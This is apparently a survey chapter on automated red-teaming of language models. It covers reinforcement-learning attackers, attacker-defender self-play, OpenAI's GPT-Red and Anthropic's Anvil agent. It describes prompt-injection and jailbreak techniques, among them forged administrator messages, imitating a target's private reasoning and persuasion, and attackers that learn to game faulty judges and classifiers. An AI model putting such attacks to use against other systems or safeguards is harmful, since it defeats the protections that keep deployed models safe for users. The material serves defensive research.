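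## Training a model to attack

The attackers in PAIR and AutoRedTeamer store what they learn in a conversation history or a library of methods, and their weights never change. A developer can instead train the attacker's weights, using the target's replies as the training signal. After training, the attacker's first prompt for a new request reflects thousands of earlier attempts. Perez and colleagues did this in 2022, and OpenAI did it on a far larger scale in 2026 with an attacker called GPT-Red.

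Training uses the same loop of attacker, target and judge. The judge scores the target's reply to each prompt, and that score is the main part of the prompt's reward. After each batch, the training program adjusts the attacker's weights to make prompts with high rewards more likely and prompts with low rewards less likely.

Write $A_\theta(p \mid g)$ for the probability that an attacker with weights $\theta$ writes prompt $p$ for the seed request $g$, and $R(p)$ for the reward. The direction in which to change the weights is

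$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R(p)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(p)\, \nabla_\theta \log A_\theta(p \mid g)\big]$$

The right-hand side contains the attacker's probabilities, which the program can calculate, and the reward, which is just a number. The target's weights don't appear, so the method works with black-box access, provided the target's owner allows a very large number of messages.

### What goes into the reward

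A typical reward has three terms:

$$R(p) = J(g, T(p)) + \lambda N(p) - \beta \log \frac{A_\theta(p \mid g)}{A_0(p \mid g)}$$

$J$ is the judge's score, as before. $N$ is the prompt's novelty compared with earlier prompts, $A_0$ is the attacker before training, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ weight the second and third terms.

The third term penalises drift from the original model. It grows when the attacker is likely to write a prompt that the original model would almost never write. Since the original model writes ordinary prose, the penalty discourages gibberish that happens to score highly.

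The novelty term is needed because rewarding success alone leads the attacker to repeat one prompt. Suppose the attacker has two prompts that can get the kitchen assistant to give the oven time. A story about a baker works 90% of the time, and a question from a food inspector works 60%. If the attacker sends the story with probability $q$ and the question otherwise, its average success rate is $0.6 + 0.3q$, which is highest when $q = 1$ and the attacker never sends the question.

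The drift penalty helps a little. With $J$ and the penalty alone, the best attacker writes each prompt with probability proportional to $A_0(p \mid g)\, e^{J/\beta}$. If the original model was equally likely to write either prompt, the trained attacker sends the story 95% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$ and 57% when $\beta = 1$. But a large $\beta$ also keeps the attacker close to the original model in other ways, and most of the original model's prompts don't work.

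*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) found this tradeoff in practice. No value of $\beta$ gave prompts that were both effective and varied, so the paper added two rewards for novelty. One rewards a prompt for differing in wording from all earlier prompts in the training run, and the other for differing in meaning, measured with embeddings. The paper also added an entropy bonus, $-\lambda_E \log A_\theta(p \mid g)$, which rewards the attacker for being unpredictable.

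An attacker can be unpredictable without finding anything new, for example by picking at random from ten old prompts. Hong and colleagues found that the entropy bonus alone slightly increased the variety of the prompts' meanings but not of their wording. Combining all the reward terms gave the most variety. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the full reward also produced more successful prompts than plain reinforcement learning did, perhaps because an attacker that has to keep trying new prompts sometimes finds better ones.

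The attacker, a version of GPT-2 with only 137 million parameters, found 196 prompts that drew replies labeled toxic from Llama-2-7B, a model with extensive safety training. The labels came from a small toxicity classifier and aren't reliable. In one of the four examples in the body of the paper, the target politely explains that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier gives this reply a 94% chance of being toxic. The other three replies are also courteous and rather strange. The attacker had learned, at least in part, to make the target set off a faulty classifier, and no novelty term can prevent that.

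### A separate goal for each attack

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) splits the problem into two steps. First, an ordinary language model produces thousands of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for the judge. The goals don't have to be good attacks, so this step can focus on variety. The researchers then train an attacker to achieve them. For the kitchen assistant, one goal might be to get the oven time for a loaf, with the question "Does this text give a baking time for bread?" The attacker would get no reward for a reply about scones.

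They also let the attacker make five attempts in a row at each goal during training, and from the second attempt onwards they rewarded it for differing from its own earlier ones:

$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t < k} \text{sim}(p_t, p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the current attempt and sim is the similarity of two embeddings. Because the formula uses the most similar earlier attempt, not the average, an attempt loses the reward if it closely copies even one earlier attempt. In one version, Beutel and colleagues first remove the part of each embedding that reflects the goal. Two attacks that use a story about a baker, one to ask about loaves and the other to ask about scones, then count as nearly the same.

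The complete reward is the product of four scores: success, similarity to an example attack for the goal, difference from earlier attempts, and brevity. Because the scores are multiplied, a very low score on one makes the whole reward low, so the attacker can't ignore one and make up the loss elsewhere, as it could with a sum. Without the brevity score, the attacker could raise its difference score by adding irrelevant text.

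The target was GPT-4 Turbo. The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training. The table shows the results for jailbreaks, averaged over ten attempts per goal and three training runs. An attack counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply.

| Attacker | Success per attempt | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
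| Rewarded for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity-driven | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, rewarded for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The second row shows the repeated attack most clearly, with near-perfect success and almost no variety. The last two rows look like a much better trade-off, but when Beutel and colleagues checked whether the replies met the assigned goals, success fell to 15% for the version with one attempt and 3% for both versions with several. Half of the success reward came from the moderation classifier and half from the goal's own question. The attackers mostly earned the first half, by drawing replies that the classifier flagged but that seldom met the assigned goal.

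The method did better on indirect prompt injection, where the goal's question was the only test of success. The untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time and the trained ones between 32% and 42%, with almost no loss of overall variety. The researchers acknowledge that results varied a lot between training runs, and the curiosity-driven attacker's success rate has an error margin of 42 percentage points.

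### Rewarding the probability of an answer

A judge that sees nothing but refusals gives every prompt the same score, and the attacker has nothing to learn from. Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Atoxia*, avoid this by doing without a judge during training. They choose the harmful answer in advance and reward the attacker according to how probable the target considers it. The attacker reads the chosen answer $y^*$ and writes a question $x$ together with the opening words $o$ of a reply. The reward is

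$$\log T(y^* \mid x, o)$$

minus the usual drift penalty, where $T(y^* \mid x, o)$ is the probability that the target would continue with exactly that answer. For the kitchen assistant, $y^*$ might be "Bake the loaf for 35 minutes at 220°C." The assistant may refuse every time in practice, but if one question makes that sentence a thousand times more probable than another does, the attacker can still learn which is better.

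Training this way requires access to the target's word probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Du and colleagues therefore trained on open models and tested the resulting attackers on other models. As judged by GPT-4, an attacker trained against Llama-2-7B succeeded against GPT-4o on 25% of AdvBench test requests with one try and 61.5% with ten. The reward can also be exploited, because the answer becomes more probable if the opening already reveals most of it. Only the drift penalty in the formula prevents this.

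The training may not have achieved much. When GPT-4 judged single attempts on AdvBench, training raised the success rate from 43.3% to 62.5% against Mistral-7B, but only from 20.2% to 22.1% against Vicuna-7B and from 10.6% to 12.5% against Llama-2-7B. On a second dataset, the success rate rose from 17.0% to 41.5% against Llama-3-8B but fell from 42.2% to 28.6% against Mistral-7B. The attack was apparently fairly strong before training, when the attacker was given an answer to work back from and allowed to write the start of the reply.

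### Training the target as well

When an attacker model is trained against a fixed target, nothing pushes it to change once it has found a prompt that works. If the target is trained too, that prompt stops working and the attacker has to find another.

Ge, Zhou and colleagues at Meta built an early version of this arrangement in *MART* (2023), starting both the attacker and the target from a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In each round, the attacker writes variations on its previous successes, and the target answers them. The researchers then fine-tune the attacker on the prompts that drew unsafe replies, and the target on its own replies that scored well for both safety and helpfulness. A flat refusal can score poorly for helpfulness, so the target doesn't learn to refuse everything.

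After four rounds, the share of unsafe replies on a test set fell from 31.4% to 4.8%, according to the safety model that also selected the training data. Human raters found a smaller improvement, from 17.2% to 8.0%. Between the first and last rounds, helpfulness fell by 3–4% on the team's own questions and barely changed on a public test.

The attacker's success rate against the current target fell from about 30% in the first round to 10% in the fourth. The rounds then ended because there were too few successful prompts to train on.

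Diao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SEAS*, train both the attacker and the target with direct preference optimisation, whose loss appears in the discussion of WordGame. For the attacker, the preferred example is a prompt that drew an unsafe reply, and the rejected example is a prompt that didn't. For the target, both examples are replies to the same prompt, and the safe one is preferred. Each round starts from 5,000 sets of example prompts. The attacker writes five new prompts per set and the target gives five replies to each, and LlamaGuard-2 judges the resulting 125,000 replies.

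The attacker and the target both started from Llama-3-8B. After three rounds, Diao and colleagues tested every version of the attacker against every version of the target. The table shows the share of unsafe replies.

| Attacker | Original target | Target after round 1 | Target after round 2 | Target after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
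| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

Each attacker succeeds less often as the target improves, apart from a small rise in the bottom row. A developer who tested the final target only with the original attacker would see failures fall from 55% to 3%, even though the newest attacker, from round 3, still succeeds 74% of the time. The final target was trained on attacks from the round 2 attacker, which it resists fairly well, but not on any from the round 3 attacker. A low failure rate against the attacker that supplied the training data is therefore weak evidence that the target will resist the next attacker.

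The attackers also improved against outside models. The success rate against Llama-3-70B rose from 6% for the original attacker to 57% for the last, and the rate against GPT-4 rose from 16% to 66%.

The target can also end up ahead of the attacker. When Diao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, as both attacker and target, the final attacker succeeded against the final target only 1.1% of the time. They describe the two experiments as consistent, but although the target improved in both, the balance between attacker and target ended up very different. They also tested the target on harmless requests that sound dangerous, and found that wrong refusals did not increase significantly on a public benchmark and decreased on their own test set.

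### One model in both roles

In SEAS and MART, the attacker and the defender each train on a batch of results from the previous round. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, which updates both sides continuously and uses a single model for both roles. The model rewrites a seed request as an attack, then answers the attack without seeing the reasoning that produced it.

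Half of the defender's score depends on whether its reply is harmless, and the other half on whether it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite score on both. Because it gains when the defender refuses a harmless request, the attacker also receives harmless seeds, which it tries to make sound suspicious. With the kitchen assistant, it could score by extracting an oven time or by wording a question about poached eggs so badly that the assistant refuses it. If the attacker didn't try to provoke such refusals, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker also loses points if its rewrite turns a harmful request into a harmless one, or the reverse.

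Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Suppose a reward model scores replies from −1 to 1, that unsafe replies score below zero, and that a plain refusal scores exactly zero. The defender wants a high score $r$ and the attacker a low one. Let $v$ be the average score at equilibrium. The defender could always switch to refusing everything, which would give it 0, so $v \geq 0$. The attacker could switch to any prompt $p$, and since no switch helps it, $r(p, D(p)) \geq v$, where $D(p)$ is the defender's reply. Together these give

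$$r(p, D(p)) \geq v \geq 0$$

for every prompt. The proof is neat, but nobody knows how to tell whether two language models have reached such an equilibrium, and the attacker in the proof can switch to any text at all, while a real one finds only what its training leads it to. "Safe" also means safe according to the reward model.

The practical results are more modest and probably more useful. Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed target. The attacker with the fixed target drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever seed it received. On models that already had safety training, self-play reduced attack success by up to 95%, though this was the largest reduction across 14 benchmarks.

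Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, object to both main features of this design. They argue that if one set of weights plays both roles, the defender is unsafe because the same model can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions. They also argue that if the attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign reversed, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer.

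Their alternative keeps the two models separate and swaps the goals instead of reversing the sign. The attacker wins if the assistant properly answers a question about baking or politely declines one about poached eggs, and gibberish achieves neither. The judge also compares two attempts and picks the better one, because language models do this more reliably than they give scores. Both sides still learn at the same time. *MAGIC* (2026) instead trains them in turn, freezing the attacker while the defender learns and then the reverse, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

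### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) combines most of these ideas. The researchers started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much computing power as OpenAI had used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. They describe it as the largest documented safety training run. The work focuses mainly on prompt injection and, to a lesser extent, on jailbreaks.

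Each training task starts as ordinary work for an AI agent, such as searching the web, reading email or editing code. The researchers then add a threat model, which specifies what the attacker can see, what it can change and what counts as success. For example, GPT-Red might be allowed to rewrite one paragraph of the soup page with the hidden saucepan advertisement. It can't alter the search tool or the assistant's standing instructions, because a real outsider couldn't change those.

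A round of self-play then goes as follows.

1. GPT-Red receives the goal and usually sees the user's latest message and the text it may replace.
2. It drafts attacks, tests them on the defender and revises them. It can write programs to try many variations at once.
3. It submits one attack. Automated checks give it a reward of zero if it has broken the limits.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
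5. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieved the goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and for completing the original task.
6. The training program updates both models.

The two rewards are usually not exact opposites. An assistant that ignored the whole page would leave out the saucepan, but it would also fail to summarise the soup and so lose part of its reward.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The researchers therefore trained it against many defenders, chosen partly because they resisted different attacks, so that it had to find each one's weakness. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. During self-play, the attacker's success rate against a given defender rose when it found a new approach and fell when the defender learned to resist that approach. The attacker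 began with crude orders to ignore earlier instructions. It later produced text that imitated the target's private reasoning, which the target then treated as a conclusion it had already reached.

Some of what the attacker learned was less useful. When one set of instructions forbade emojis and other symbols, another attacker from the same project asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguities like this one, so even a judge made of ordinary code has weaknesses that an attacker will learn to exploit through training.

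They also came close to a fair test of whether feedback helps the attacker, which the studies of PAIR and TAP lacked. An untrained attacker either made a number of independent attempts or sent the same number of messages in sequence, reading each result before revising. The sequential approach succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of messages.

### Old opponents and new ones

GPT-Red could break nearly all the models it trained against, up to and including GPT-5.5. This shows that the training worked, but an attacker can do well against the models it trains with by memorising their quirks. Earlier attackers trained against one fixed defender did this, and they were worse against models they hadn't trained against.

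The researchers took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them against older GPT-5 models that had not taken part in that training. The attacks worked more often on these models, in some cases nearly twice as often. This is good evidence that the attacks transfer, though only to weaker models.

A better test used new scenarios from a public competition in indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's project announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. Training doesn't account for the whole gap. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it could submit only one attack, and did much better once it could test drafts on the target. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never try.

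The most realistic test involved a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs that chats with customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red attacked the real machine, using forged message details to pose as a trusted administrator, and achieved all three goals. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results. The attack would have been harder for an ordinary attacker, because GPT-Red had a description of the system and could watch the simulated agent's actions.

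In a further test, GPT-Red tried to steal data from a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten new scenarios. It did about as well on the easy scenarios as a GPT-5.5 that had not been trained to attack, and it kept making progress on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled.

### Hardening GPT-5.6

OpenAI didn't release GPT-Red. It used the model's attacks to train GPT-5.6, as it had done with weaker attackers for several earlier models. OpenAI and Wallace and colleagues report the following failure rates for GPT-5.6, the first of which is for the version called GPT-5.6 Sol.

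| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% |
| Direct injections that imitate the target's reasoning | 4.1% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and coding tasks kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the competition | 0% |

The 0.05% figure is real progress, but it concerns injections that a user types in directly, and these come from the same attacker that supplied the training data. The fourth row is a harder test. For part of it, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. Some of the failures may be grading errors, since the tests contain ambiguous cases. The improvement over older models is still large. GPT-5.1 failed on 94.8% of the attacks that imitate its reasoning.

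The SEAS results suggest testing a version of GPT-Red trained against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had finished training before it wrote the attacks for GPT-5.6. In the competition's scenarios it could try out drafts on the new model, but its weights had not adapted to that model. In SEAS, one more round of training raised the attacker's success rate from 25% to 74%, so the retrained GPT-Red might do much better than 4%. OpenAI more or less plans to find out, since it intends to keep training stronger attackers against stronger models.

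The results also provide little evidence about jailbreaks, on which GPT-Red had less training. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes using more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that work for many different requests.

A model can resist attacks by becoming less useful, for example by ignoring web pages or refusing anything unusual. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 for this, on both general abilities and tasks designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected. It gives no figures for either test, unlike Diao and colleagues, who published their rates of wrong refusal. The claim is plausible, because a defender that abandoned its task would have received low rewards throughout training.

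## Agents that run the whole attack, and how much the attacker's ability matters

OpenAI used an enormous amount of computing power to turn GPT-5.5 into a specialist attacker. Giving a capable general-purpose model a goal and letting it work out the attack takes less computing power. In PAIR and TAP, a hand-written program controls when to stop and almost everything else except the wording of the prompts. An agent makes these decisions itself, usually with software tools and somewhere to keep notes.

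Suppose somebody tells an agent to get an oven time out of the kitchen assistant. The agent might start with a few ordinary questions and note which subjects lead to refusals. It might then try a story about a baker, get a partial answer, spend an hour on something else, and return to the story because its notes show that nothing else came as close. It may also write a small program to compare a hundred replies. TAP can't return to a prompt it has deleted.

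This freedom makes the results harder to explain. Mehrotra and colleagues measured the effect of TAP's topic check by removing it and running the search again. But an agent's procedure changes from run to run and comes largely from the underlying model, so it is more natural to vary the model.

Some agents design an attack that other programs run. GPT-5 did this in AgenticRed, and agents wrote new attack algorithms in *Claudini* (2026). A finished algorithm runs without the agent, so anyone with a copy can use it.

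### Ten turns with a reasoning model

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, used about the simplest design possible. The attacker was a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It had no tools, no search tree and no judge inside the loop. Its standing instructions contained the seed request, advice on handling refusals and some suggested ways to persuade. The conversation opened with "Hi!" and continued for ten turns, and the attacker could plan in private notes. As in Crescendo, the earlier conversation stayed in the target's context.

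Each of four attackers tried 70 harmful requests on each of nine targets, with ten messages for each request, for a total of $4 \times 9 \times 70 \times 10 = 25{,}200$ messages. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for instructions that a layperson could follow. The researchers also scored 100 replies, and their averages agreed closely with the judges'.

They report an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests drew the top score of 5 at least once, from any target in conversation with any attacker. Each request had 360 chances. The share of individual replies that scored 5 ranged from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) repeats the 97.14% without this explanation, in a passage added later.

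The results for each attacker are more informative, though the percentages below still count a request as successful if any of the nine targets gave a top-scoring reply.

| Attacker | Requests with a top score | Average score | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.0% | 1.85 | Stops after a success |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.1% | 2.19 | Keeps asking for more detail |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% | 1.70 | Thanks the target and stops |
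| Qwen3 235B | 12.9% | 0.55 | Gives away its plan |

The targets differed even more. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply to two of the 70 requests (2.9%), o4-mini to 34.3%, GPT-4o to 61.4% and DeepSeek-V3 to 90%.

Hagendorff and colleagues ran two control experiments. In the first, they sent the requests directly to the targets, and no target averaged more than 0.56, so the conversations had raised the scores. In the second, they replaced the attacker with DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and gave it the same instructions and a random subset of the requests. Only four of 900 replies got a 5, and the average was 0.885. The researchers conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate.

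Reasoning alone doesn't make a model a good attacker, since Qwen3 235B is a reasoning model and its average was lower than DeepSeek-V3's. One poor attacker without reasoning also can't show that reasoning is necessary. GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model, ran Crescendo quite well inside a program that handled the scoring and backtracking. The results may only mean that a good reasoning model can do some of the planning that used to require such a program.

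The attackers were also less autonomous than the title suggests. A short instruction to jailbreak the target, without the advice, did not seem to work. With the advice, the attackers mostly used the kinds of persuasion it suggested and added little of their own. About 85% of the time they flattered the target or tried to build rapport.

Hagendorff and colleagues warn of "alignment regression", in which each more capable generation of models gets better at undermining the safety training of other models. Their experiment can't establish such a trend, because it compares only four attackers and doesn't relate the attackers' success to any measure of general ability.

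### Anvil

Anthropic's Anvil is much closer to a full agent. It runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel, and each one attacks a target model and its safety classifiers together. These classifiers are separate models that block dangerous inputs or outputs. Researchers can suggest initial strategies, but each session then chooses its own. According to 智东西, Anvil grew out of an earlier Anthropic project called Investigator Agent. Most of the figures below also come from 智东西's account of Anthropic's technical post.

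In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with deadlines, Anthropic set a goal for such a system to outperform the combined work of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. It declared the goal complete on October 19, 2026, more than two months early. Anthropic didn't name the system, but the results it announced match those published for Anvil in November.

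The main comparison used eight biology questions from the bounty and three generations of the classifiers that protect Anthropic's products, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 pairs and an equally severe one in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounties. In one bounty, people worked for more than seven weeks and a total of 430 hours, and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

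Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average than people's at the same number of requests, so sending more messages is unlikely to explain its win. Its three universal jailbreaks, which work on several questions with small changes, beat the best two from people both on average and in the worst case.

People still had the wider range of ideas. Anthropic took samples of both sides' attacks and had Claude sort them into 54 strategies.

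| Who found the strategy | Number of strategies | How well they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil scored higher on 21 |
| People only | 18 | Median score 0.38 |
| Anvil only | 6 | Median score 0.65 |

People found 48 of the strategies and Anvil found 36. The strategies that only people found tended to score lower, so they may be of little use to an attacker, but a developer would probably still want to know about them. The exact counts depend on the samples and on how finely Claude divided the strategies.

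In the cybersecurity tests, the target model had to carry out an entire attack in a simulated environment without triggering its classifiers. Outside experts attempted 22 of 24 combinations of task and model and reported success on 11. Anthropic then found that in nine of those 11, the experts had used another model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code. This broke Anthropic's rule that the target model must perform every step, so only two successes were valid. The rule is sensible for testing a safeguard, but a real intruder would have no reason to follow it. Anvil succeeded on all 24 combinations and took between half an hour and three and a half hours to find its first successful attack.

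Anthropic also compared Anvil with its previous best automated system. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cyber tasks and the older system completed 75. The older system could rewind a conversation, much as Crescendo's program does, but it had no tools for examining the classifier's scores or exploring more complex strategies. If the two systems ran on different Claude models, the difference in results can't be attributed to those tools alone. Outside attackers normally can't see a classifier's scores, so Anvil's results may overstate what the same agent could do with black-box access.

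The safeguards still raised the cost of an attack by as much as 28 times. Most cyber tasks took between 100 and 1,000 messages with the safeguards off and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them on. On ExploitBench, the hardest of the four test sets, Anvil needed about 2,800 messages per task.

### What improved when the classifiers improved

Anthropic also used Anvil to develop defences, mainly classifiers that stop a model from revealing its private reasoning. The team built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. Testing with the library took about three hours instead of a day and still ranked the safeguard versions in the same order. The table compares earlier and later versions. Opus and Fable are families of Claude models, and the request counts show how many requests Anvil needed for half of its sessions to reach a substantial leak.

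| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that got through | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests needed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests needed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The defensive work cut the failure rate against fixed attacks almost eightyfold, but it made a successful attack only about three times as expensive for an agent that could change its approach. The SEAS experiments showed a similar difference between old and new attacks.

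In real traffic, extraction from Fable 5.1 fell to zero, which is encouraging, though Anthropic cautions that it introduced other protections over the same period. Anvil could still extract from the model with a few thousand requests, so perhaps the people who tried had less skill or gave up sooner.

In this work, Anvil also found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200. The experts apparently sent theirs in a little over 27 hours, or about one a second, so they can't have been typing them. The comparison is probably between an agent that considers each request and people running scripts that send many. After about 102,200 requests, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The worst leaks Anvil found were about as severe as the worst the experts found.

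Anthropic reports that Anvil usually succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model. This supports the idea that the attacker's ability matters, but a proper test needs many attackers and many targets.

### Ability, or the gap?

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, ran that test on more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They used 22 open models as attackers and 29 models as targets, with four existing attacks: PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP, which rewrites a request using persuasion techniques. Each pair tried 50 requests from HarmBench, with up to 25 attempts per request. A judge that took no part in the attacks checked every reply, and a request counted as successful if any attempt worked.

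The team measured ability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering subjects from engineering to philosophy. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. The rank correlation is above 0.88 in one part of the paper and above 0.84 in another, both strong. Targets with higher scores were harder to break, and success fell fastest once the target outscored the strongest attacker.

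Panfilov and colleagues then combined the two scores into one number. Write $a$ for the attacker's score and $t$ for the target's, both between 0 and 1. The capability gap is

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the fitted relation is

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k\delta + b$$

where ASR is the share of requests that succeed. The logit stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so a straight line in logits becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages. For the median target, leaving out four unusual ones, $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. If attacker and target have the same score, $\delta$ is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. An attacker scoring 0.62 against a target scoring 0.40 should succeed on about 68% of requests.

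It is tempting to conclude that the gap, not the attacker's ability, determines success. For any single target, however, the two explanations are the same. The target's score is then a constant, and the relation becomes

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k\operatorname{logit}(a) + \big[b - k\operatorname{logit}(t)\big]$$

where the bracket is just a fixed number. Each target's curve would fit equally well with the attacker's score alone on the horizontal axis. The same applies to Anvil's results with stronger base models. The gap adds something only if one curve works for many different targets.

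Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve to targets from the open Qwen2.5 family, and it closely predicted how often attacks succeeded against closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. This is the best evidence that the curve holds for models outside the fit. But the closed models all outscored every attacker, so the test covered only the half of the curve where the attacker is weaker.

How strong an attacker must be also depends on the target's safety training. Llama 3 models needed a stronger attacker than Qwen2.5 models with the same score. The only exceptions to the general trend were Llama-3-8B and the three Llama-2 models, which were far harder to break than their scores predicted. Llama-2-7B scores only about 0.2 on the exam but resisted attackers with three times that score. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Meta made the Llama-2 models overcautious and trained Llama-3-8B on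 adversarial prompts. Later Llama models followed the general trend again.

The results from Hagendorff and colleagues are consistent with this. With the same four attackers, success ranged from 3% to 90% depending on the target, and Llama 3.1 70B was much more resistant than DeepSeek-V3, which is newer and far larger. So the attacker's ability is a good guide to which attacker will do best against a given target. The gap in ability between attacker and target is more useful for comparing targets with similar safety training, but a developer's safety work can matter more than either.

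A benchmark score can also underestimate an attacker. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* describes trained "investigator agents" with only a billion parameters that jailbreak much larger models. Training also made GPT-Red a much better attacker than its base model. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their curve would not capture such jumps, but add that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

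The curve also assumes at most 25 attempts. Anvil and its targets were all Claude models, so the gap in ability between them may have been small, in which case the curve predicts success on roughly a third of requests. Anvil succeeded on every combination in the cyber test, but it could send thousands of messages and had better tools than PAIR or TAP. Because the curve describes short, fixed loops, it isn't much use for predicting what a persistent agent will do.

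### Which abilities help

Attack success correlated most strongly with scores on the exam's social-science sections, including psychology, and less with scores on science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on persuasion, which would also fit the flattery in Hagendorff's conversations. The evidence is fairly weak, because stronger models do better on almost every section, which makes all the correlations high, and because answering multiple-choice questions about psychology isn't the same as persuading someone.

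The attacker's ability mattered more than the judge's. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and varied the judge that gave them feedback. Better judges raised the success rate when only the prompt they picked as best counted, because they picked more accurately, but they barely changed it when all 25 prompts counted. This adds to the doubt about how much PAIR gains from its scores, although both attackers were small models (7 and 8 billion parameters) and may not have been able to use better feedback well.

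A strong attacker model can also make an attack method look more effective than it is. Panfilov and colleagues attribute much of Crescendo's original success to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker. With the same attackers and similar budgets, TAP and PAIR did better overall than Crescendo, although Crescendo did better on some of the more resistant targets.

They also used the median curve to forecast how well people will do against future models. They gave a human red-teamer a score of 0.898 on the exam. Against a target scoring 0.95, the curve predicts that the red-teamer will succeed on about 11% of requests. The forecast treats a person as another language model running PAIR or TAP, which is a big assumption, because people carry what they learn from one request to the next and invent new kinds of attack. The poor results of Anthropic's bounties are consistent with the forecast, but the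 classifiers had also improved, so the results don't confirm the forecast's explanation.

### When the attacker refuses

A capable model is of little use as an attacker if it won't carry out the attack. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes recognised that it had jailbroken its target, cited ethical concerns and withdrew from the conversation. Qwen3 235B often confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Hagendorff and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3 for their control experiment partly because its weak safety training made it less likely to refuse.

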